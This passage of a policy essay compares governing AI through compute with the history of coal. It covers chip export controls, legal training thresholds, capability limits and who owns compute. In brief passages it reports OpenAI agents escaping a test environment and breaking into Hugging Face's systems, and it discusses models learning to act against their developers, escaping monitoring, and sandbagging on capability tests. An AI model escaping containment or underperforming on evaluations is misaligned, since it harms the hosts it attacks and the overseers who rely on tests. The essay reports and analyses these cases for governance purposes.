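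Trust may be harder to restore than supply. Analysts told Kok and colleagues that the November rule turned Chinese chips from a back-up plan into a priority. The economist Tan Kong Yam concluded that China cannot depend on the goodwill of American executives, however influential. If Chinese companies agree, they would keep buying from Huawei even if Washington lifted the controls, and the United States would have permanently given up a market in exchange for a delay of some years.

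Beijing has behaved as if it agreed. It urges companies to buy Chinese chips, and it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The shipment would have added compute equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's production in 2026. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, although the US government had granted some licenses.

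Erich Grunewald, who compares compute to oil and steel, argued that if scarcity were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on AI chips. China has now done something close to that. Chinese officials are probably accepting slower progress in models for a while to give Huawei and SMIC a protected market to grow in, as many governments have done for young industries, rather than because they think a shortage is good for AI companies. They would be unlikely to do this if they thought a few months' lead in AI would settle the contest with the United States.

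This refusal also weakens the claim that American controls caused the push for Chinese chips. A government that turns away chips it is allowed to buy would probably have protected its own producers anyway. Selling it more Nvidia chips would not have stopped Huawei. China had already reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips in 2018, after the US banned sales to ZTE, four years before the first rule.

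A bigger weakness in the argument that the controls backfire is that Chinese chipmakers no longer lack customers. SMIC is nearly full and has a queue of more than a year, so new orders raise prices and profits but do not produce more chips until SMIC gets more machines, which the United States and its partners also restrict. Nobody can carry the design of an ASML lithography machine abroad in their head, as a British mechanic could with a spinning frame. The chip controls give China more reason and more money to build its own industry, but the equipment controls slow its progress.

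The net effect depends on how fast money and engineers can replace foreign chipmaking machines. Huawei's expected output and Epoch AI's doubts about Chinese lithography suggest that the controls will reduce China's compute on balance until at least 2028, and probably until 2030. After that the critics could be right, which matters most if AI takes decades to change the balance of power.

### No China without controls

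Economists who study coal can compare thousands of cities near coalfields with thousands far from them. The chip controls provide only one case, China, and nobody can observe what its AI companies would have done with free access to Nvidia's chips. If Chinese companies trail American ones by a few months, the controls may have failed, or they may have kept Chinese companies from catching up or taking the lead.

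The period before the controls provides little basis for comparison. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than eight weeks after the first rule, so nearly all competition between chatbots has taken place since the controls began. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023. Part of China's chip shortage has also been its government's own choice since it began refusing chips, so the size of the shortage alone doesn't show the effect of American policy.

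Amazon offers a rough comparison from outside China. It faces no controls, designs its own AI chips and owns vastly more compute than Moonshot. Raschka found that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it was released on December 1, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. Amazon may care less about open models than Moonshot does, and one company is weak evidence, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the amount of compute alone decides who builds the better model.

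A better comparison may soon be possible within China. The November rule should hurt companies that rented abroad much more than those with large data centers at home, just as coke smelting favored cities near coal over cities far away. If Moonshot and MiniMax fall further behind during 2027 while Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba keep pace, that would be good evidence that denying compute works. If the start-ups keep up, either they will have found chips elsewhere or they needed fewer than expected. The test would be imperfect because the start-ups may rent from the larger companies, leaving those companies with less compute.

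## Law and proposals: governing AI through compute

The United States restricts exports of compute to hold back a rival. Governments could also use compute to supervise AI companies at home, or to check that other governments are keeping an agreement. Sastry and colleagues made the fullest early case for these uses. Their group of 19 included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and five people then at OpenAI.

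### Why regulators look at chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms and trained models, because chips are physical objects and the others are files that anyone can copy and send. They name four properties of chips that help.

Chips are detectable, because frontier training takes thousands of them in one place. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and manages perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train would therefore need about 32,000 H100s running for three months and drawing around 45 megawatts. A company can hardly hide such a site from its electricity supplier. Chips are also excludable, since a seller can refuse to deliver one, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. They are quantifiable, because an inspector who knows their number, speed and running time can work out the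 most compute they could have supplied. Finally, their supply is concentrated in a few companies.

Sastry and colleagues think these properties could give governments three capacities. The first is visibility, or knowing who is building what. Cloud companies and AI developers could report large training runs, and an international registry could record the owner of each chip, so inspectors would notice if thousands went missing. The second is allocation, or influencing which systems people build and when. For example, governments could give safety researchers or poorer countries cheap compute, or jointly build one large AI project.

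Enforcement is the most intrusive of the three. Manufacturers could limit the connections between chips so that buyers could not join thousands of them into a training cluster. They could build chips that stop working unless an authority renews their permission, or chips that start a very large training run only after several parties enter their keys. Much of this technology still needs basic research, and the 19 co-authors disagree about which measures would be desirable.

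Governing AI through compute requires that developers need compute and that governments can deny it to them. It does not require that compute decide which country leads. Inspectors could use chips to track AI development even if the country with the most chips fell behind.

### Coal by the same four tests

| Property | AI chips | Coal |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large data centers stand out by their size and power use | Pits, railways and ports were easy to watch, but millions of hearths and boilers were not |
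| Excludable | Sellers can refuse new chips, but old ones keep running | Sellers could refuse coal, and a buyer without other sources ran out within months |
| Quantifiable | Operations per second, times running time | Tons, though coal for coke and coal for heating differed in value |
| Concentrated supply | A few companies at several stages | Many exporters worldwide, but single coalfields dominated some regions |

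Coal was more excludable than chips are, as Britain's pressure on Norway showed, but its supply was not concentrated on a world scale. Coal and compute also share a weakness that the four properties leave out. No one can tell from a ton of coal whether it will heat a rail or a gun barrel, or from a count of operations whether a model will design drugs or break into computers.

How concentrated coal production was depends on the area considered. After the Second World War, the Ruhr produced about nine-tenths of West Germany's hard coal, and steelworks in France, Belgium and Luxembourg needed its coke. Western governments tried twice within four years to control this coalfield jointly.

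### The Ruhr Authority and the Coal and Steel Community

France and Belgium had already tried to take Ruhr coal by force. They sent troops in January 1923 after Germany fell behind on reparations, which it paid partly in coal. Miners and railway workers stopped work, and coal deliveries collapsed at first. The last troops left in 1925.

The International Authority for the Ruhr was a gentler form of control, but the victors still imposed it. The United States, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created it in April 1949. West Germany joined that November, and in the parliamentary debate the opposition leader, Kurt Schumacher, called Chancellor Konrad Adenauer the "chancellor of the Allies". The European Coal and Steel Community replaced it in 1952. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg put their coal and steel under a High Authority whose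 rules applied to all six.

| Power | Ruhr Authority, 1949–1952 | Coal and Steel Community, from 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Demand figures on Ruhr coal, coke and steel | Demand figures from any firm, send inspectors to check them, and fine firms that lied |
| Allocate | Divide Ruhr output between Germany and export | Share out supplies in a serious shortage, and set production quotas in a crisis, with the consent of the member governments |
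| Forbid | Object to prices, freight charges and trade practices that favored German buyers | Ban cartels, block mergers and stop price discrimination |

The Ruhr Authority's export quotas caused resentment when coal was short. In the winter of 1950–51, Germany had to keep exporting coal while its own factories lacked fuel, and it imported more expensive American coal to cover part of the shortfall.

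The occupying powers, not the Ruhr Authority, limited German steel to 11.1 million tons a year. German mills made about 12 million tons in 1950, after the Korean War had begun and Western governments wanted the steel for their own defense. The governments could measure the excess exactly, but they no longer wanted the limit, so nobody cut output back to it.

The Community had much stronger powers, but its member governments did not always let it use them. In 1959, cheap oil and American coal had left unsold coal piled up at European pits, and the High Authority asked to impose production quotas. The governments refused. They did allow steel quotas from 1980 to 1988, and the Community fined companies that exceeded them.

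Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, had said that pooling coal and steel would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France and Germany have stayed at peace, but control of coal can explain only a little of that. American troops were stationed in West Germany, both countries feared the Soviet Union, and both were growing rich quickly. Western governments rearmed West Germany from 1955, so a shortage of steel did not restrain it. Coal also fell from roughly three-quarters of the six countries' energy in 1950 to about a third in 1970. If control of coal had kept the peace, we would expect the peace to have weakened as coal became less important.

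The Community may still have helped in other ways. The historian Alan Milward argued that it solved France's problem of securing Ruhr coke for a growing steel industry. It also gave officials from former enemies a common institution, from which the later European Communities grew. Coal suited that purpose mainly because both sides had something to gain from cooperating on it. France accepted inspectors in its own mines, which the Ruhr Authority had never required. American chip controls resemble the Ruhr Authority more than the Community, because the United States sets limits for China that do not apply to its own companies.

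### Training thresholds in law

Legislators have so far used compute mainly to find out what AI developers are building. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the same threshold.

| Law | Threshold, in operations | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
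|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, the Commission's power to impose fines in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, with more duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish safety plans and model reports, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
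| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶, and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI, an American think tank, considers required disclosure the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out its law to affect AI governance in other countries.

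These laws use the threshold only to determine who has duties, and none of them limits how large a model anyone may train. In the EU, exceeding the threshold creates a presumption that a developer may contest, and the Commission can also designate smaller models or change the threshold. California's law requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year. It also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, an example of what Sastry and colleagues call allocation.

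A law can use a compute threshold to cover the right company and still miss a serious incident there. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of its frontier development. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold of SB 53. That threshold is based on harm, not compute. The law mostly counts an incident as critical if someone dies or is injured, or if the incident points to a much greater risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his stricter 2024 bill instead. Newsom had objected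 to that bill partly because it covered only the largest models, although small specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

### Washington's control over releases

The federal government has gone further than the states without setting any compute threshold. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis of October 2026 describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the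 framework.

The episode weakens one premise of compute governance. Sastry and colleagues say that restricting access to trained models is much harder than restricting access to chips, which is true of models that people can download. But Anthropic's customers use its models on computers that Anthropic controls, so an official needed only to give one company an order. A government may find a domestic developer's finished model easier to control than the chips used to make it. It has no such power over foreign developers or weights already on the internet, and chips remain the better point of control in those cases.

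### What a training threshold misses

Because methods keep improving, a fixed compute threshold covers fewer and fewer of the abilities that worry regulators. If methods become three times as efficient each year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵ after about two years. The same tenfold drop takes one year at the fastest published rate of improvement and nearly six at the slowest.

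In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released during the year took no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many took considerably less. backslashN (2026) notes in a LessWrong comment, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining. California counts that training too, so many of these models probably fall below its threshold, although some of them advanced the frontier. The European threshold is ten times lower and should still cover most of them. Anthropic remains subject to the California law as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold. Another commenter replied that the most capable Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

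backslashN is more worried about international agreements. Under one proposal, known as Plan A, developers could safely publish new methods, because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If 10²⁶ operations are now enough for a frontier model, there are far more clusters to watch. Huawei's data center at Horinger could do that much in about five weeks, if its chips ran as efficiently as in the example above.

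Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that better methods give more people access to a given ability but also help those with the most compute, who usually reach each new ability first. A rule for the largest developers therefore gives governments early warning, and they can use the time before others catch up to prepare defenses. The argument is sound, but it supports a compute threshold only as a source of warning, not as a way to stop abilities from spreading. The warning is also short, and if followers are only months behind, the ability will spread before a legislature passes a law in response.

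The second objection is that all three laws count the compute that goes into building a model but ignore the compute used to run it. A developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies on one problem. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that this could make training thresholds unworkable, since a model below the threshold could outperform one above it if its user ran enough inference.

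Inference also needs chips, so the objection weakens the case for thresholds more than the case for compute governance in general. A registry of chips, or a rule that cloud companies must know their largest customers, covers both training and inference. Ord notes that regulators also benefit if a model needs a lot of compute to perform at its best, because people who steal or download its weights then gain less unless they also have many chips. This would reduce the largest difference Sastry and colleagues found between AI and uranium, which is that people can run a published model without the compute that went into training it.

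But inference is harder to detect than training. The chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, so developers put them close together. Copies of a finished model can run independently, so a company can spread them over many ordinary data centers in several countries.

### Surveillance and overreach

Regulators would have to look inside data centers to see inference, which raises the objection that supporters of compute governance take most seriously. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn of threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and too much power for whoever runs the controls. They propose exempting small-scale computing, developing monitoring that reveals as little as possible, and using compute controls only for risks that would be too serious to deal with afterward. They also want governments to periodically review the list of controlled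 technologies and give companies procedural safeguards.

The exemption for small users is more realistic for AI than it would have been for coal. Households burned about a third of England's coal in the 1860s, so accounting for all of it would have required inspecting homes. Training a frontier model takes about 32,000 H100s, more than any hobbyist owns. But if efficiency keeps improving, models with dangerous abilities will take less compute to train. A threshold lowered to keep covering them will reach universities and small firms, and regulators will then have to choose between exempting small users and controlling dangerous models.

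Events of 2026 also give reason to doubt that governments would respect the safeguards. The Commerce Department used a law written for exports to force the Anthropic withdrawal, and outsiders cannot judge a framework whose terms the administration does not disclose. Chips that officials could switch off remotely would let such a government act faster.

Foreign customers would also have reason to avoid such a chip. In July 2025, while members of Congress were proposing that exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of reaction among the risks, because a control that drives buyers to other suppliers covers fewer chips.

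### Limits on capability instead of compute

If compute predicts a model's capabilities less well each year, regulators could measure those capabilities directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in November 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

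Their suggested measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that actually came next, then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gave three successive pieces of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, before they teach the model to solve problems or hold a conversation.

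A commentator from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pointed out that perplexity reflects compute, data and methods together, so a limit on it would not loosen as methods improved. He doubted it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone (reply quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks that limits designed to keep moving amount to no limits. OpenAI answers that shared rules are needed to keep cautious developers from falling behind, and says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive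 disadvantage.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a reply on December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and adds Anthropic's own figures, but sees serious problems with limits based on loss. Loss misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The table shows Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on a general capability index, as given in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

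| Model | Capability score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | About the same as o1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower than o3, so better |
| o1 | 142.5 | About the same as GPT-4o |
| o3 | 149 | Higher than GPT-4.5, so worse |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's 22-point gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

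Kaplan also thinks developers could evade the limit with almost no sacrifice, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. And if a rule restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's general ability, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

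These additions answer the first objection but strengthen the second. A developer can deliberately train or prompt a model to do badly on a test of finished ability, just as it can worsen the loss. The developer, or an auditor it lets in, also has to measure both on the model itself. Chips and power lines are visible from outside, so a government that distrusts its rival can still learn something from them. Capability limits therefore suit companies under one legal system, where a court can compel access, better than they suit the United States and China. A crude count of compute may be more useful for an agreement between those two countries than an accurate measure that neither can verify.

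Several recent proposals target the use of AI to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement when it continues from one generation to the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included a speed limit on it among his principles for legislation, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the same month, California's government published recommendations that would let the state cap self-improvement and order the shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). One of its four outside advisers, Gillian Hadfield, co-wrote the 2024 paper on compute governance.

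A bill introduced in California in December 2026 would apply such a cap through compute. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would have to report every month how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent verifiers would check the reports. The state's emergency services office could limit the compute used to build more capable systems. Companies could still serve as many customers as they liked, and the limit would not depend on a test score that they could manipulate. But the same chip can serve customers and run experiments, so verifiers could not tell how companies use their chips just by counting them. They would need to see the companies' own records, as the High Authority's inspectors did in coal mines and steelworks.

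## Who holds the input: concentration in coal and in compute

California's bill would apply to very few companies, because few own or rent enough chips to build frontier models. Some regions also had few coal owners, or had owners who acted together as if they were few. Decades of records show what they charged, how they dealt with their miners and what they got from governments.

### The Newcastle cartel

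London burned coal from the northeast of England, which reached the sea along two short stretches of river, the Tyne and the Wear. This made the trade easier to control than mining in general. In the eighteenth century a group of large owners, the Grand Allies, rented rival pits to keep them shut, including St Anthony's for £300 a year. Clark and Jacks report that in 1770, when 31 collieries were selling coal to London through the Tyne, the Grand Allies were paying to keep another 11 idle.

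That year the owners on both rivers made a wider agreement, the Limitation of the Vend, to limit the amount of coal sold to London. It lasted, with lapses, into the 1840s. By around 1800 it covered 50 mines with about 130 owners or leaseholders.

Allen (2023), in *The Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842*, estimates how much the cartel added to the price of coal. He uses coal prices from towns across England to work out the cost of moving a ton by sea, river, canal and road, then subtracts that cost to get the price at the place of loading. The cartel restricted only the London trade, so he can use the price local buyers paid at the pit as the price without the cartel.

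| Shillings a ton | 1695 | 1795 | 1842 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price at the pit, for local buyers | 2.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Price at the riverside, for London | 3.8 | 8.0 | 11.8 |
| Difference | 1.1 | 3.2 | 6.6 |

The sea voyage cost about 10 shillings in 1842, so Londoners paid roughly 21.5 shillings, and the cartel's margin could have been as much as 30% of that. This estimate is uncertain. The 1795 difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a simpler version of Allen's equation puts the 1842 difference at 8.6 shillings. Some of the difference must be the cost of carting coal from pit to river, and London probably got the better coal. Allen notes that Elaine Tan, who followed prices over time, found much smaller effects. The earlier studies that Clark and Jacks review mostly conclude that the cartel failed to limit output, because its incentives were badly designed, enforcement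 was lax and newcomers could open mines.

Clark and Jacks's own finding that landowners received only about a tenth of the pithead price is compatible with a profitable cartel. Coal-bearing land was plentiful but shares of the London trade were scarce, so the mine operators could have kept most of the cartel's gains.

In 1795, taxes added about 7 shillings to the price of each ton of coal in London, more than the cartel added. Parliament abolished these taxes in 1831. The cartel's margin was larger in 1842 than in 1795, so the owners may have kept part of the tax cut.

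The northeastern coal owners' influence on Parliament is easier to prove than their influence on prices. When new canals threatened to bring Midlands coal to the Thames, the owners had limits written into the canals' founding acts. One clause barred Oxford Canal boats from carrying coal downstream from Oxford. Another limited the Grand Junction Canal, which met the Thames just west of London, to 50,000 tons of coal a year, when ships were bringing more than two million. The canal companies profited too. By Allen's equation, Warwickshire coal cost 27.4 shillings a ton at Oxford in 1842, just below the 28.7 shillings for Newcastle coal that had come by sea and up the Thames. Allen concludes that "monopoly trumped geography and technology", until railways brought in competing coal.

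London, which had no other large supplier, paid more for coal than foreign buyers and the industries of the northeast did. The cartel did not try to raise export prices. Its seventy years of control over a vital fuel brought the owners money and friendly laws but did not give Britain power over its rivals.

### The Ruhr syndicate

German owners were more tightly organized. In 1893, companies with about 87% of the Ruhr's output founded the Rhenish-Westphalian Coal Syndicate. Each company received a quota, and a joint office in Essen sold the coal and set the prices. The syndicate cut output in slumps to hold prices up, and charged less where it competed with British coal. It lasted until the Allies dissolved it in 1945.

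Large customers such as steelmakers avoided depending on the syndicate by buying mines, since coal that a company burned in its own works did not count against its sales quota. The Prussian state also sought influence over the syndicate, and in 1904 it bid for Hibernia, one of the largest mining companies. The owners and their banks issued new shares to keep the state from getting a majority, and it did not gain control until 1917.

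Still, the government could override the owners when it cared enough. During the First World War it threatened to impose a compulsory syndicate unless they renewed their own, and a 1919 law made membership compulsory.

### Miners and the vote

Workers could hold coal back too. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that this ability won ordinary people in industrial countries much of their political power, and that the threat of stoppages drove much of the spread of voting rights and social insurance. Coal came from a few districts, took huge numbers of men to dig, load and carry, and traveled by railways and canals with few alternative routes. A strike at the pits, or at a few junctions and docks, could therefore stop factories, trains and ships across a country. Miners also worked out of their managers' sight and were used to making their own decisions.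 Mitchell reports that American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for major industries between 1881 and 1905.

In Mitchell's account, workers lost this power with the shift to oil. Oil needs few workers, and they stay above ground under supervision. Pumps and pipelines move it, and a tanker can head for another port if dockers strike. He also argues that American planners used Marshall Plan aid to move Europe toward oil partly to weaken the coal miners.

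Some events fit the theory well. A general strike in Belgium in 1893, in which miners were prominent, won the vote for all adult men, although richer and better-educated men received extra votes. When about a million British miners struck in 1912, Parliament passed a minimum wage law for the mines within weeks.

Critics object that Mitchell makes politics follow too directly from the layout of the energy supply. Finland, which had no coal industry, gave all adults the vote in 1906 after a general strike in which railwaymen played a large part, when revolution had weakened its Russian rulers. The Ruhr had one of the largest mining workforces in Europe, and about 200,000 of its miners struck in 1905. They won changes to the mining law, but Prussia's voting system favored the rich until 1918.

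Miners also lost strikes. In 1844 miners in the northeast stayed out for months while London still depended on their coal, but the owners evicted them from company houses and brought in replacements. In 1926 British miners held out for about seven months, then went back to longer hours and lower pay. Mitchell's theory explains why a coal stoppage hurt, but whether the miners won depended on which side ran out of money, stocks or political support first.

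### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

The table lists chips owned and chips used separately, in millions of H100-equivalents. Companies had bought about 20 million in all. The figures for use cover each company's frontier models and have wide ranges. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. The spending figures include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

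| Company | Owned, end of 2025 | Used for its own frontier AI | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 1.6 | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | No estimate | About $170 billion |
| Amazon | 2.5 | No estimate | $220 billion |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.0 | Up to $145 billion |
| Oracle | 1 | No estimate | Not in this count |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | About 0.6 | 0.6 | Up to $88 billion |
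| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.7 | Rents |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.2 | Rents |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and nearly zero for a market of tiny firms. Under their 2023 guidelines, American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. By this measure, ownership of AI compute is less concentrated than the industries that supply it. It scores between 1,250 and 1,400, while high-bandwidth memory, which has three makers, scores about 3,900, and contract chipmaking scores more than 5,200 because of TSMC's large share.

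The leaders must also keep buying compute to hold their position. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and expects it to grow at a similar rate in 2026. If Google bought nothing for a year while everyone else kept buying, its share would fall from 25% to about 10%. The five companies in the table with spending plans will invest up to $828 billion this year, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). All but Microsoft spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Hardly anyone else can raise such sums, which protects the leaders from newcomers. But spending this much also makes them depend on lenders and shareholders, who became alarmed and sold at the end of October.

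A chip owner has much less reason than a coal owner to withhold supply. Coal does not spoil in a closed pit, and the Grand Allies could keep a pit closed for £300 a year. An idle data center can cost its owner nearly $200 million a month in revenue, and its chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. In 2026, cloud companies are building data centers as fast as they can get power.

Memory makers are better placed to imitate the Vend, and some have tried. Between 1999 and 2002 several of them, including Samsung and the firm now called SK hynix, fixed the prices of ordinary memory chips. Those two pleaded guilty in the United States and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million respectively. In the present shortage, memory makers can charge high prices without any agreement.

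### Developers that rent

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, but it owned almost none of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as the main suppliers of Anthropic. The law firm BCLP says the executives negotiating these partnerships now make some of the most consequential decisions in AI. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also own shares in the developers they supply. Microsoft has held about 27% of OpenAI since a restructuring in 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the two companies' expected stakes in Anthropic after it sells shares to the public. Amazon's and Google's shares generally carry no votes, and an entity for the founders will hold 50.1% of the voting power.

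Suppliers' hold over Anthropic comes mainly from contracts and debts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has signed leases for $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. The 9% interest on the Broadcom notes is added to the debt instead of falling due in cash, so if Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing, it would owe about $65 billion after five years.

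Suppliers of compute also depend on their customers. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, and Amazon booked a gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon would lose a great deal of money if it cut Anthropic off. Anthropic also buys from several suppliers, which weakens the hold of each. One of the newest is a competitor, xAI, which agreed in the spring to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

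Smaller developers don't have this bargaining power. The hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so a start-up or university with a fixed budget could afford about 23% less compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Epoch AI also considers a scenario in which the two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share would grow by a third each year and reach about 80% after five years.

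That is more an illustration than a forecast. Epoch AI points out that once the largest developers have taken over most existing capacity, they can grow only as fast as the world builds more. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, and only a dramatic acceleration of economic growth could pay for that.

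Most countries depend on the same few companies for finished models as well as chips. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models in June, customers lost access to them for nearly three weeks.

### Who could stop the chips

British mines employed about 1.1 million people in 1913. Estimates of the permanent staff at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest in the world, range from about 100 in early reports to 1,700 in later ones. If these workers walked out, the operator could run many of its customers' requests at other sites. In Mitchell's terms, inference resembles oil, which a tanker can carry to another port. A large training run is harder to move, but delaying one inconveniences the developer more than the public.

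Workers earlier in the supply chain have more power, because there are fewer factories to switch to. Nobody could quickly replace TSMC's engineers in Taiwan or the ASML technicians who maintain TSMC's machines. Their power is still mostly untested. When a union at Samsung held the company's first strikes in 2024, Samsung said production had not suffered.

People who build models have had the clearest success. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. Their threat worked because Microsoft had offered them jobs and had the chips for them to use, so a large owner of compute stood to gain from the revolt. If AI systems take over more of the research, such threats will be less effective.

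A compute stoppage could do more harm than a coal strike, if anyone could organize one. A country can stockpile coal before a strike, as the British government did before the miners' strike of 1984–85, but nobody can stockpile answers from an AI system. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht makes this point about countries that import AI.

### Hosting as an oil state

Leicht (2025) asks whether a country could become an "AI oil state" by filling its territory with data centers. He suggests that such a country could earn steady income from renting out chips and, with enough market share, raise prices by faking shortages or repairs. In a severe crisis between the United States and China, it could switch sides and take its chips with it. It could also gain influence over large economies that were slow to recognize AI's importance by supplying the compute they lacked, much as Qatar did in Germany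 when Russian gas stopped.

His yardstick is a major oil power in the 2010s, which had about 5% of world production. He thought the United Arab Emirates might reach 5 to 10% of the world's compute, with about 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, if its 2025 deal with Washington went through in full. But based on Epoch AI's figures, if the world's stock triples again this year, it will be about 60 million, and 2 million would be just over 3% of that.

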